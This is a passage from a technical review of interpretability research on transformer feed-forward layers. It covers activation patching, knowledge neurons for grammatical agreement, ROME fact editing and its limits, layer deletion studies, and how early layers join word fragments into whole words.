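The task part is the column's mean minus the overall mean, the word part is the row's mean minus the overall mean, and the pair part is whatever remains. For the Eiffel Tower and the city question, the 10 points are the overall mean of 3 plus a task part of 3, a word part of 2 and a pair part of 2. The city question raises "Paris" by 3 more than average whichever landmark the prompt names, as we would expect from a step that makes the answer a city. The Eiffel Tower raises "Paris" by 2 more than average whatever the question, like an association between two words. The last 2 points appear only when this landmark and this question occur together.

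Four of the cells are enough for a quick check for pair parts. Without them, changing the question from country to city would add the same amount for every landmark. Here it adds 3 for the Colosseum and 7 for the Eiffel Tower, so pair parts are present. This check needs four prompts, while ordinary patching compares two.

Every cell in the table must score the same answer. If each cell scored its own correct answer instead, a layer that stored every fact equally strongly would raise all the scores by the same amount, and the split would show no pair part. A small table can also suggest a shared step where none exists. Suppose that a layer's only entry adds 9 to the score of "Paris" when the prompt asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in. In a three-by-three table, that 9 splits into an overall mean of 1, a task part of 2, a word part of 2 and a pair part of 4. With 30 landmarks instead of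 three, the spurious task part shrinks to 0.2.

A pair part doesn't prove that the layer holds separate entries either, because a rule that combines a word with its context can also produce one. One such rule multiplies a vector for each word by a vector for its grammatical role, then adds up the products. It gives "dog" different vectors as a subject and as an object without storing either one. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained encoders with this structure to imitate the activations at each layer of a language model on simple subject-verb-object sentences. In a patching experiment on OLMo, the encoders supplied the difference between the two prompts in place of a second run of the model. The effects were nearly identical in size and location to those of ordinary patching. This is evidence that a shared way of combining words and roles can account for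 patching effects on such sentences, whichever components of the model carry it out.

An experiment on real facts comes closer to isolating a task part. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 3,000 neurons for each of several relations, or kinds of factual question. Setting their outputs to zero lowered accuracy on held-out facts with the same relation, which shared no names with the facts used to find the neurons. The neurons therefore contribute something to the relation that doesn't depend on particular names. Only some of the held-out facts were affected. The paper suggests that this is because the neurons' effects accumulate, so disabling more of them would disrupt more facts.

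### Two neurons for grammatical number

Grammar suits this kind of test because the right answer is clear for nearly any word. Niu and colleagues used it to examine a 2022 claim by Damai Dai and colleagues that facts are stored in a few "knowledge neurons". They applied Dai and colleagues' search method to agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "Carl cures those horses" rather than "Carl cures that horses". Their main model, BERT, fills in a hidden word using the text on both sides, and here it had to choose the determiner that matched the noun.

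The search gives each neuron a score,

α_i = a_i ∫₀¹ P′(γa_i) dγ

where a_i is the neuron's normal activation and P(x) is the probability of the correct word when the activation is x. The integral adds up how much that probability changes as the activation rises from zero to normal. The researchers kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum in a large enough share of prompts, and adjusted that share until between two and five neurons remained.

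They ran the search on 283 combinations of a determiner and a noun, placing each combination in 1,000 different sentences. One neuron in layer 10 turned up for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another, in layer 9, turned up for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither appeared for the opposite number. (A third neuron also favoured "this" and "that", but Niu and colleagues excluded it because it was strongly involved in a few cases with "these", so the two neurons look tidy partly by selection.)

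They had searched for the neurons using only "this", "that", "these" and "those". They then set each neuron's activation to zero and measured the effect on other words that can precede a noun. Suppressing the plural neuron made "two", "both", "several", "multiple" and "various" less likely, and most singular determiners, such as "one" and "every", more likely. The same two neurons also emerged from sentences with irregular plurals such as "oases" and from sentences with an adjective before the noun. Suppressing them in those sentences had effects of similar size, which would not happen if the neurons only detected a final "s" next to the determiner.

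By the definition used here, this is a shared operation, at least on a small scale, because one neuron responds to plural nouns in general and promotes a whole class of words. Niu and colleagues draw a more sceptical conclusion, because that class doesn't match the grammatical one. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" significantly less likely, though "scattered" doesn't require a plural noun ("scattered rioting" is grammatical). The probabilities of words such as "any", "all" and "unified" shifted too. They argue that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. That is a good reason not to call it a rule of grammar, but it is much weaker evidence that the neuron treats each word separately, since the same statistical tendency covers many nouns and modifiers.

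Suppressing the neurons changed few of the model's grammatical predictions. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% in the most affected set of sentences and by 2.0 to 2.7 points in three others. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concentrate information but that the rest of the model determines the final prediction. They add that the same kind of edit works poorly for facts, with success rates between 1.66% and 47.86% in earlier tests by other researchers. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Knowledge Localization* that assigning each fact to a few fixed neurons may be too rigid. These findings don't favour lists over rules, since a model could spread either across many neurons. Suppressing individual neurons had less effect in the larger LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less.

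The researchers also ran causal tracing on grammatical sentences in GPT-2 XL. Tracing on facts had shown an early feed-forward site and a late attention site, but determiner-noun agreement did not show this division. For subject-verb agreement, as in "The key to the cabinets is", the average feed-forward effect was strongest around layers 30 to 35, after the attention peak near layer 25. Many individual facts didn't show the two sites either, and the average over facts also had a weaker feed-forward effect at the late site.

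Niu and colleagues take this to mean that the division of labour between the two kinds of layer is unstable. The result does count against treating the early feed-forward site as a stage that every prediction passes through. But the evidence from determiners is weaker than the evidence from verbs. In the example they show, the model has to continue "Rebecca was criticizing these good" with "documentaries", whose probability stays between roughly 0.005% and 0.006% throughout. Many other nouns would fit, so the trace measures tiny changes in the probability of one arbitrary choice.

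### How ROME rewrites a layer

The strongest-looking evidence for stored associations comes from editing them. Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether changing one feed-forward layer could replace a fact, for example by moving the Space Needle to Paris. ROME leaves W_in alone and changes W_out, which turns the list of neuron activations into the layer's output. It has three steps:

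1. Find the layer's activation pattern for the subject, k_s. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Space Needle" and averages the neuron activations at the last subject token.
2. Find a new output, v_new. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
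3. Change W_out so that k_s now produces v_new, while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible.

(Meng and colleagues call k_s a key, but it covers all of the layer's neurons at once, unlike the key of a single neuron.) The last step has an exact solution:

W_new = W_out + (v_new − W_out k_s)(C⁻¹k_s)ᵀ / (k_sᵀC⁻¹k_s)

The matrix C records how strongly neurons are active, alone and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added term is one column multiplied by one row, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. For any other activation pattern k, the edited layer's output is

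W_new k = W_out k + m(v_new − W_out k_s), with m = (k_sᵀC⁻¹k) / (k_sᵀC⁻¹k_s)

The whole change applies to the edited subject, for which *m* is 1, but if a subject's pattern does not overlap with k_s after the adjustment by C⁻¹, *m* is 0 and nothing changes.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model had initially assigned a low probability. After editing, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100.0% of 7,500 cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For other subjects, whose correct answer was still the old one, the edited model gave that answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then described Curie as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan,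 as working in astronomy and astrophysics, which was close to its mistake about him before the edit.

Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around the 18th layer, close to the peak in causal tracing. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

### Synonyms, reversals and other subjects

The rephrased prompts keep the subject's name, so Niu and colleagues added two harder tests. In the synonym test, they edited a person's field of work, for instance changing Anaxagoras's from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the edited model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a". In the symmetry test, they edited which country a city is the capital of, then gave the model the country and tested which city it named as the capital. After an edit from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada"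 to "Ottawa is the capital of Italy", the model should give "Ottawa" a higher probability than "Rome" as the capital of Italy.

| Model | Test | Success on the edited prompt | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Synonym | 99.82% | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, city named first in the edit | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, country named first in the edit | 99.79% | 25.17% |
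| LLaMA-2 7B | Synonym | 100% | 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, city named first in the edit | 100% | 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Symmetry, country named first in the edit | 100% | 33.64% |

Niu and colleagues also give examples in which the subject changes. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia". Another edit changed the verb in "The authors near the taxi drivers are" to "is". The model then made the same error after "The authors near the dancers", but still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers" and "The pilots near the dancers". They conclude that ROME changes only the association between particular tokens.

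Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) tests edits by replacing the subject with an alias or synonym, by reversing the relation, and by asking for consequences of the new fact. For example, a model edited to say that Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also change his university city from Dublin to Boston. According to Niu and colleagues, the editing methods compared in that paper scored about 50% on such tests and 90% on simple paraphrases. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced another alias test, in which a model given a new sibling for the musician Prince should also list that person as a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses this alias test.

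An edit can still work when words are replaced with synonyms. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) corrected GPT-2 models' judgements of whether statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" are plausible. They adapted a successor of ROME that spreads its changes over several layers, so that it could edit at the subject, the verb or the object. They then tested the edited models on versions with a synonym for each part, such as "Dirt absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs grease", and on statements whose judgements should not change, such as "Rocks absorbs oil". They report that the edited models did well on both kinds of test, while ordinary further training improved results on one but worsened them on the other. The task was easier in one respect, because the models had first been trained to answer only "True" or "False", so an edit did not have to carry over from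 "linguistics" to "linguist".

### Why a narrow edit reveals little about the layer

An edit can be narrow even if the layer it changes works by a general rule. In an invented layer with three neurons, the first is active for every plural subject, the second only for "authors" and the third only for "pilots":

- authors: k = (1, 3, 0)
- pilots: k = (1, 0, 3)

The layer adds 4 times the first neuron's activation to the score of "are" relative to "is", and ignores the other two neurons. A single rule for plurals therefore gives both "authors" and "pilots" a score of 4. Suppose someone then uses ROME to make "authors" take "is", with a target score of −4. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and has no effect, *m* for "pilots" is (1 × 1) / (1² + 3²) = 0.1. The edit lowers the score for "authors" by 8 and the score for "pilots" by 0.8. "Authors" ends at −4 and takes "is", while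 "pilots" ends at 3.2 and still takes "are".

In practice, C narrows the edit further, because it gives less weight to neurons that are often active in ordinary text. If the first neuron's entry in C is ten times as large as the others', *m* falls to about 0.011 and "pilots" ends at 3.9. The edit has added an exception for one word to a layer that had one rule for both. ROME would produce the result seen for "authors" and "pilots" in GPT-2 XL whether the layer stored a separate association for each word or applied one rule to both.

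The other failures have similar explanations. In the symmetry test, the prompt "The capital of Italy is" doesn't contain "Ottawa", so the activation pattern that triggers the edit never occurs in full. Meng and colleagues had already pointed out that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing both directions takes two edits. The right answer is also debatable, since an edit that moves Ottawa to Italy doesn't specify that Rome is no longer the capital. In the synonym test, the subject stays the same, so the trigger still works, but v_new doesn't carry over because it was optimised to raise the probability of "linguistics" and not "linguist". A model that had learned the fact in training might well use one vector for both words, whereas ROME's vector is optimised only to produce the edited answer.

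The success with paraphrases needs the same caution. An autoregressive model processes "Space Needle" before the words that follow it, so the layer's activations at "Needle" are identical for "is located in" and "can be found in". The edited layer therefore doesn't have to recognise the paraphrase. The 96.4% does show that later layers can use the new output for differently worded prompts, so the edit does more than make the model repeat "Paris" after one fixed string.

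A successful edit shows that a layer can store a new entry, but the layer need not have held the old fact in the same form. This limits Meng and colleagues' argument as much as Niu and colleagues'. Niu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Peter Hase and colleagues that found discrepancies between the results of causal tracing and the effects of ROME, which further weakens the case for inferring storage from successful edits. Disturbing something already in the layer and seeing which words change is a more useful way to learn how the layer normally treats different words. Niu and colleagues did this when they suppressed the plural neuron, and the effect spread well beyond the words they had used to find the neuron.

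### Patching with other words

Patching studies that change the words avoid the problem with editing, because they use activations the model itself produced. But they patch different parts of the model, and only some isolate the feed-forward layers.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, changed one word in an instruction such as "You are a good student". They tested 16 descriptions, including "sharp", "dumb", "Asian" and "White", on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly using Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model. For ten pairs of descriptions, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly under the first description and incorrectly under the second. They then patched the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately.

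Early feed-forward layers and middle attention layers had the largest effects. Patching the first feed-forward layer only at the descriptive word worked nearly as well as patching it at every token, and the effect at that word faded quickly in later layers. Early feed-forward layers had no direct effect on the answer, so later components must have used their output. Poonia and Jain propose that the early layers turn the word into a richer representation, which middle attention layers pass on. Either a separate entry for each word or a shared transformation of the embeddings would produce this pattern.

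Near-synonyms may help tell these apart. Swapping "good" and "sharp" had a noticeably smaller effect than swapping other pairs, and "bad" and "dumb" showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The small effect for "good" and "sharp" mostly reflects how similarly the whole model treats the two words, although it is also what we would expect if early layers map words with similar meanings to similar outputs. Poonia and Jain measured the absolute change in the correct answer's score relative to the other options, and did not divide it by the total difference between the two runs. The model gave nearly the same probabilities for "good" and "sharp" to begin with, so patching had little to restore. Only 71 questions qualified for that pair, against 272 for "good" and "bad".

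Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, ran the reverse test, keeping the word and changing its meaning. They studied words such as "bank" and "mouse" in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They replaced the whole residual stream vector in one context with the vector from the other context at the same layer and position. When they did this in the early layers of GPT-2 small, about 34% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the context that supplied the vector. The match rose to 77–79% for the middle layers and 96–97% for the late ones. The other two models showed the same pattern.

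The late figure is almost guaranteed, since the last vector at a position determines the prediction there. The rise from early to middle layers is more informative, because it suggests that the model adds information about the context to the word's vector. A table with one fixed output per token could not add this information. However, the swap moved whole residual stream vectors, so it doesn't show whether attention or feed-forward layers added the information. Some of the sentences are also doubtful. In a related experiment, the researchers kept the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" for all three models, but an autoregressive model has the same vector at "pen" in both, because the words that settle the meaning come later.

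The clearest evidence of a shared operation comes from changing the language. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) examined how Google's Gemma 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs in English and Spanish. They swapped singular subjects for plural ones and separately patched residual stream vectors, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 and the feed-forward layer that follows it had large effects at the last token.

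A single neuron accounted for most of that feed-forward layer's direct contribution in English. Gemma's layers are gated, so the neuron's activation can be positive or negative. A positive activation promotes plural verb forms and a negative one promotes singular forms, including the Spanish forms in the test. The sign depends on the attention head's output, which varies mainly along one direction in the residual stream, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other.

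To test whether this signal was common to both languages, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction from English sentences alone and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effect, and the model's other likely continuations stayed mostly the same. A second Gemma model, Gemma 2 2B, had a similar head. In that model, the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb with both singular and plural subjects, but completely reversed it only with plural ones.

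This is a better test than reusing a rule on more English nouns, because Spanish subjects and verbs mostly have different tokens. It also suggests how agreement could work for both "authors" and "pilots", with attention extracting the subject's number and a feed-forward neuron converting it into a preference among verb forms, whichever noun supplied it. GPT-2 XL may do this differently, but the narrow ROME edit is not evidence that it does. The sharing in Gemma 2B was only partial. A later feed-forward layer, layer 17, contributed notably more in Spanish, and the researchers found neurons there that were specific to languages other than English. The verbs in both datasets were forms of "to be" and "to have", so although the neuron works for many subjects, it may only promote a short list of common verbs.

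## Evidence for processing stages, and how early layers join word fragments

The number-agreement neuron in Gemma does one job for many words, but a processing stage has to do its job at a given depth for nearly all inputs. Researchers look for stages by removing or rearranging whole layers and measuring what the model loses. They have found good evidence that early layers do different work from late ones, but most of it doesn't separate the effects of feed-forward layers from those of attention. The main exception is the evidence on the joining of word fragments, an early stage that researchers have studied in detail in several experiments.

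### Deleting and swapping layers

In this part of the literature, a "layer" usually means a whole block, including both the attention layer and the feed-forward layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that when researchers deleted these blocks one at a time, only the first was crucial. Deleting any other block made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

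Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a larger version on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. They either deleted a block, so that its input passed unchanged to the next one, or swapped two neighbouring blocks. When they did this in the middle of the models, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Swapping did less harm than deleting. Deleting or swapping the first block ruined the predictions in every model, spreading the probability over a great many tokens. In some models, swapping the last two blocks did similar harm.

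These results show that the blocks at the beginning and end of a model perform functions that the middle blocks can't. They are weaker evidence about what the middle blocks do. If swapping neighbouring blocks does little harm to performance, a single middle block probably isn't a stage by itself, though a run of similar blocks might be. An average over ordinary text can also hide losses on a small set of predictions. The predictions that changed when a block was deleted might be scattered at random, or they might be the few that depended on something stored in that block.

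### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine the deletion results with other measurements, taken in up to 16 models from five families, and propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence | Part of the model examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting the first block is catastrophic; early attention favours nearby tokens | Whole blocks and attention |
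| Feature engineering | Build up features that depend on context | A word's sense is easiest to read in the middle, while the next token is still uncertain | Residual stream |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint | Feed-forward neurons |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end | Feed-forward neurons and whole blocks |

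Most of the evidence about feed-forward layers concerns the last two stages. Lad and colleagues identified two kinds of neuron by multiplying each neuron's value vector by the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of a model's depth, after which suppression neurons outnumbered them.

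This shows what the neurons can add to the residual stream, but not when they activate. A further test trained classifiers on neuron activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and occasionally better than the model itself. That fits with many neurons contributing jointly to a prediction, but the classifiers show only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it in the same way.

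To study sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran parts of the model twice. Repeating blocks in the later half made the final prediction more confident. The repeated blocks again included attention as well as feed-forward layers.

Lad and colleagues call the boundaries between stages approximate. Several stages may occur in one block, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. So the four stages are a reasonable description of how the typical computation changes with depth, but weaker evidence about any one feed-forward layer.

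### Switching off one component from a given depth

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, tested the effects of attention and feed-forward layers separately in Pythia-410M, a small model with 24 layers. They set either all attention outputs or all feed-forward outputs to zero from layer *k* onward, then measured how far the intact model's top-ranked token fell in rank and how much the entropy of the prediction changed. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the model gives one token all the probability.

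For the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when", their results include the following. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Switched off from layer | Rank of original first choice, no attention | Rank, no feed-forward | Change in entropy, no attention | Change in entropy, no feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 7 | 29 | 0.03 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
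| 8 | 9 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.16 |

The first two rows show how much depends on the first feed-forward layer. The original choice fell to rank 29,138 with every feed-forward layer off, but only to rank 29 when the first layer alone was left on.

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final choice of token depends more directly on feed-forward layers than on attention. For this prompt, that is true only when the intervention starts early. When it started at layer 8 or later, the original choice ranked about as well without feed-forward layers as without attention, and sometimes better. The later feed-forward layers still controlled confidence, and the researchers report that removing them could make the probabilities far too concentrated. This agrees with McGrath and colleagues' finding that late feed-forward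 layers normally lower the score of the preferred answer, but it's hard to reconcile with a last stage in which feed-forward neurons sharpen the prediction.

The timing also differed between words in one sentence. In the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods", the researchers switched off attention at every position except the last. Switching it off from layer 2 onward changed the entropy of the prediction by 5.13 after "recognition" but only 0.44 after "symbolic". From layer 10 onward, the change was 0.97 after "recognition" and 2.39 after "symbolic". A stage that began and ended at the same layer for every token would not produce this pattern.

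The study tested only one model and reports detailed results for two prompts. The researchers acknowledge that switching off a component in many layers at once can push the model into states it never normally reaches. The results are stronger evidence for a division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers than for any particular boundary between stages.

### Whole words at the last fragment

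Joining fragments, or detokenization, is easier to test than the other stages because researchers know what the result should be. For example, after the model processes the fragments "un", "h" and "appiness", it should have something like a vector for "unhappiness".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for such vectors, mainly in Llama 2-7B. They split words that the model normally receives as one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last fragment with the input embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. When a typing error had caused the split, as in "develoment", the closest embedding at the best layer was still that of the correctly spelled word about 40% of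 the time.

Words that the tokenizer actually splits into several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the last fragment into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. When the vector came from the best layers, between 5 and 7, the model reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with the vector from every layer, so either these words have no single vector or the method can't find it.

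To see what feed-forward layers contribute, the researchers applied the embedding comparison to the feed-forward outputs alone. With misspelled words, at least one feed-forward output matched the correct word 70% of the time, a few layers before the residual stream did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and zeroed only the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%, while zeroing the same number of randomly chosen feed-forward outputs had little or no effect.

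Part of that drop follows from the design, because the researchers used the same comparison to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the loss. In a second test, which avoids this problem, the model had to name the capital of a country whose name the researchers had split in two. It answered 88% correctly with nothing removed, 74% with random feed-forward outputs removed, and 41% with the outputs that matched the country's name removed. This is good evidence that the model uses these outputs, although removing other outputs at the same depth would have been a fairer control than removing outputs at random depths.

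Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign that early layers join word fragments. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a vector, to identify the current token and its neighbours in Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B. At the last fragment of a word or name, but not at other tokens, the probes' accuracy in identifying that fragment and the ones before it fell quickly over the early layers. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a trace of the model replacing the fragments with a unit of meaning.

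Probes can't show which component removes the information, but Feucht and colleagues also argue more directly for storage. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and nobody could work out the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling". They conclude that such arbitrary links between tokens and meanings need "some kind of storage system, implicit or otherwise". This seems right, since the model must have learned the link between "pat", "rolling" and guards from text in which they occurred together. But each word need not have its own entry in one layer. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon that combines several vectors to form a word and may hold the same word in more than one layer. They explicitly contrast it with a key-value dictionary.

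### Pairs of words that share a fragment

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* uses activation patching to separate what attention and the feed-forward layer contribute to a joined word. Its main experiments use Llama 2-7B and 8,933 English words that each have a single token. The researchers ran each word whole and split in two, and measured success by what they call canonicity:

canonicity = cosine similarity of h_split and h_whole

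Here h_split is the residual stream vector at the last fragment, h_whole is the vector for the intact word, and both come from layer 30 of 32. A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Canonicity also tracks the model's predictions. The most likely next token was the same after the split word as after the intact one in 78% of cases in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. For instance, after "ad" and "vanced", the model continued with words like "technology", as it would after "advanced". But after "advance" and "d", it continued with "raft" and "iet", apparently treating "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

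The researchers then paired a split that worked with one that failed, in two ways:

- In 6,409 pairs, the last fragment was the same and the first differed. "po" + "or" gave a good vector for "poor" (0.91), but "err" + "or" gave a bad one for "error" (0.48).
- In 6,254 pairs, the first fragment was the same and the last differed. "fo" + "lder" worked for "folder" (0.94), but "fo" + "od" failed for "food" (0.51).

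They copied one component's output at the last fragment from the successful run into the failed one, and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. A patch would close 100% of the gap if it brought the vector in the "error" run as close to "poor" as it was in the "poor" run.

When the first fragment differed, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. Patches before layer 1 had no effect, because no information from the first fragment had yet reached the last one. When the last fragment differed, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output of layer 1 closed 53%.

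Attention could still be important for "folder" despite the 1%. Both words in the pair begin with "fo", so attention delivers nearly the same signal in both runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, which leaves little to transfer. This cancellation limits all word-swap experiments, but here the experiment uses it deliberately to isolate the feed-forward layer. The first 53% reflects both attention and the feed-forward layer, which then processes the patched signal.

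The patches changed predictions as well as vectors. The most likely next token matched that of the successful intact word in 3.5% of runs before the attention patch and 27.6% after it. The feed-forward patch raised this share from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patching in activations from unrelated words barely helped. Another control used ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which share a last word but don't form a single word. The attention patch closed 6.2% of the gap for these sequences, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same modified measure. Layer 1 attention therefore has some effect in ordinary text too, but a much larger one when there are fragments to join.

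Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Their output pointed only weakly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The feed-forward layer combines this small signal with the embedding of the last fragment.

When the researchers set the feed-forward output of layer 1 at the last fragment to zero, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78. No other feed-forward layer had a larger effect, though removing the one in layer 0 lowered canonicity by a similar amount. Removing any single feed-forward layer after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. Even 0.78 is well above the values for failed splits such as "err" + "or", so layer 1 does much of the joining but not all.

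This places the joining of word fragments in earlier layers than Kaplan and colleagues did for the same model. The difference between the two measures may explain much of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues counted a word as joined only when a vector resembled the word's input embedding, but a feed-forward layer could supply what later layers need to build the word long before the vector resembles that embedding.

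### Twelve models and longer words

The researchers repeated the experiment in twelve models from eight families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Gemma 2. In all of them, attention carried information from the first fragment, and a few nearby feed-forward layers joined the fragments. The depth varied with how the model represents the order of tokens. In six models that use RoPE, a scheme that makes attention work with relative distances between tokens, the residual stream at the last fragment held enough information to close 80% of the gap by layer 3 at the latest. In five models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, this happened between layers 5 and 10. The researchers suggest that relative distances make it easier for an attention head to find the previous fragment, but they did not test this explanation.

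Words split into more pieces took more layers to reach the 80% mark. In Llama 2-7B, two-piece words reached it at layer 2 and six-piece words at layer 6, with the middle pieces relaying information from the first to the last. In GPT-2 XL, two-piece words reached it at layer 7 and four-piece words at layer 17.

That last figure matters for the tracing experiments on facts, where restoration in GPT-2 XL worked best around the 17th layer at the last token of a name. Names often have several tokens. If the model joins these at the same pace as word fragments, some of what restoration recovers at that depth could be the joined name rather than a fact about the person or thing named. The experiment on words did not include names, so this is only a possibility.

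The test on artificially split words left out words that naturally have several tokens, because these have no intact version to compare with. Joining matters most for these words, and Kaplan and colleagues could not recover the whole word for more than a fifth of them. The artificial splits are useful because they are probably rare in training. The tokenizer would normally encode "poor" as one token, so the model has probably encountered "po" + "or" rarely, if at all, in that position. A list restricted to common token sequences would handle such splits poorly. The many successes suggest a more flexible mechanism, although some words do appear in training in more than one tokenization. Llama 2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four.

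### Does a smooth response rule out a lookup?

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* goes further and argues against stored entries. The researchers multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. They found no threshold, plateau or step, and concluded that this "rules out a discrete key-value retrieval account" of what the layer does for each input.

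The conclusion doesn't follow, because the multiplication happens after the layer has done its work. Let r be the residual stream before the layer adds its output, and m the output for a particular word. The altered run continues with

r + αm

Changing α moves the vector along the same straight line whether m came from a table or a general rule. As an invented two-dimensional example of a pure lookup table, suppose the vector for the intact word points in the direction (1, 0), the residual stream before the layer is r = (4, 3), and the table entry for this pair of fragments is m = (2, −3).

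| α | r + αm | Similarity to the intact word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 3) | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (5, 1.5) | 0.96 |
| 1 | (6, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (8, −3) | 0.94 |
| 4 | (12, −9) | 0.80 |

The similarity rises smoothly to a peak at α = 1 and then declines, as in the experiment, even though the entry is entirely discrete. A smooth curve therefore doesn't show that the layer computes its output rather than retrieving a stored entry.

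Later layers could in principle have turned this smooth change into a step, so the lack of a step is some evidence that they did not. But the reported values are averages over words, which could look smooth even if each word had a sudden threshold at a different α.

The claim also doesn't apply to the accounts it cites. Geva and colleagues' key-value memory is a weighted sum over many neurons, so it should produce graded responses. Kaplan and colleagues' soft lexicon isn't a discrete dictionary either.

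### What a stronger test would need

A test of retrieval has to change what goes into the layer. Let x_A and x_B be the vectors that enter the layer 1 feed-forward layer at the last fragment of two split words. An experimenter could move gradually from one to the other and record the layer's own output,

FFN(x_A + λ(x_B − x_A)), for λ from 0 to 1

before any later layer changes it. If the layer has sharply separated entries, the output should stay near the first word's, then switch quickly to the second's. If it blends its inputs smoothly, the output should change throughout.

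Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this for almost a whole model at once. They moved in 50 steps between two prompts' residual stream vectors after the first layer, and measured how far the final vector shifted. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the final vector hardly moved at first, jumped near the middle, then hardly moved again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps became sharper with training and in larger models. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) likewise found that models push natural activations apart into separate regions, while artificial ones mostly share a region.

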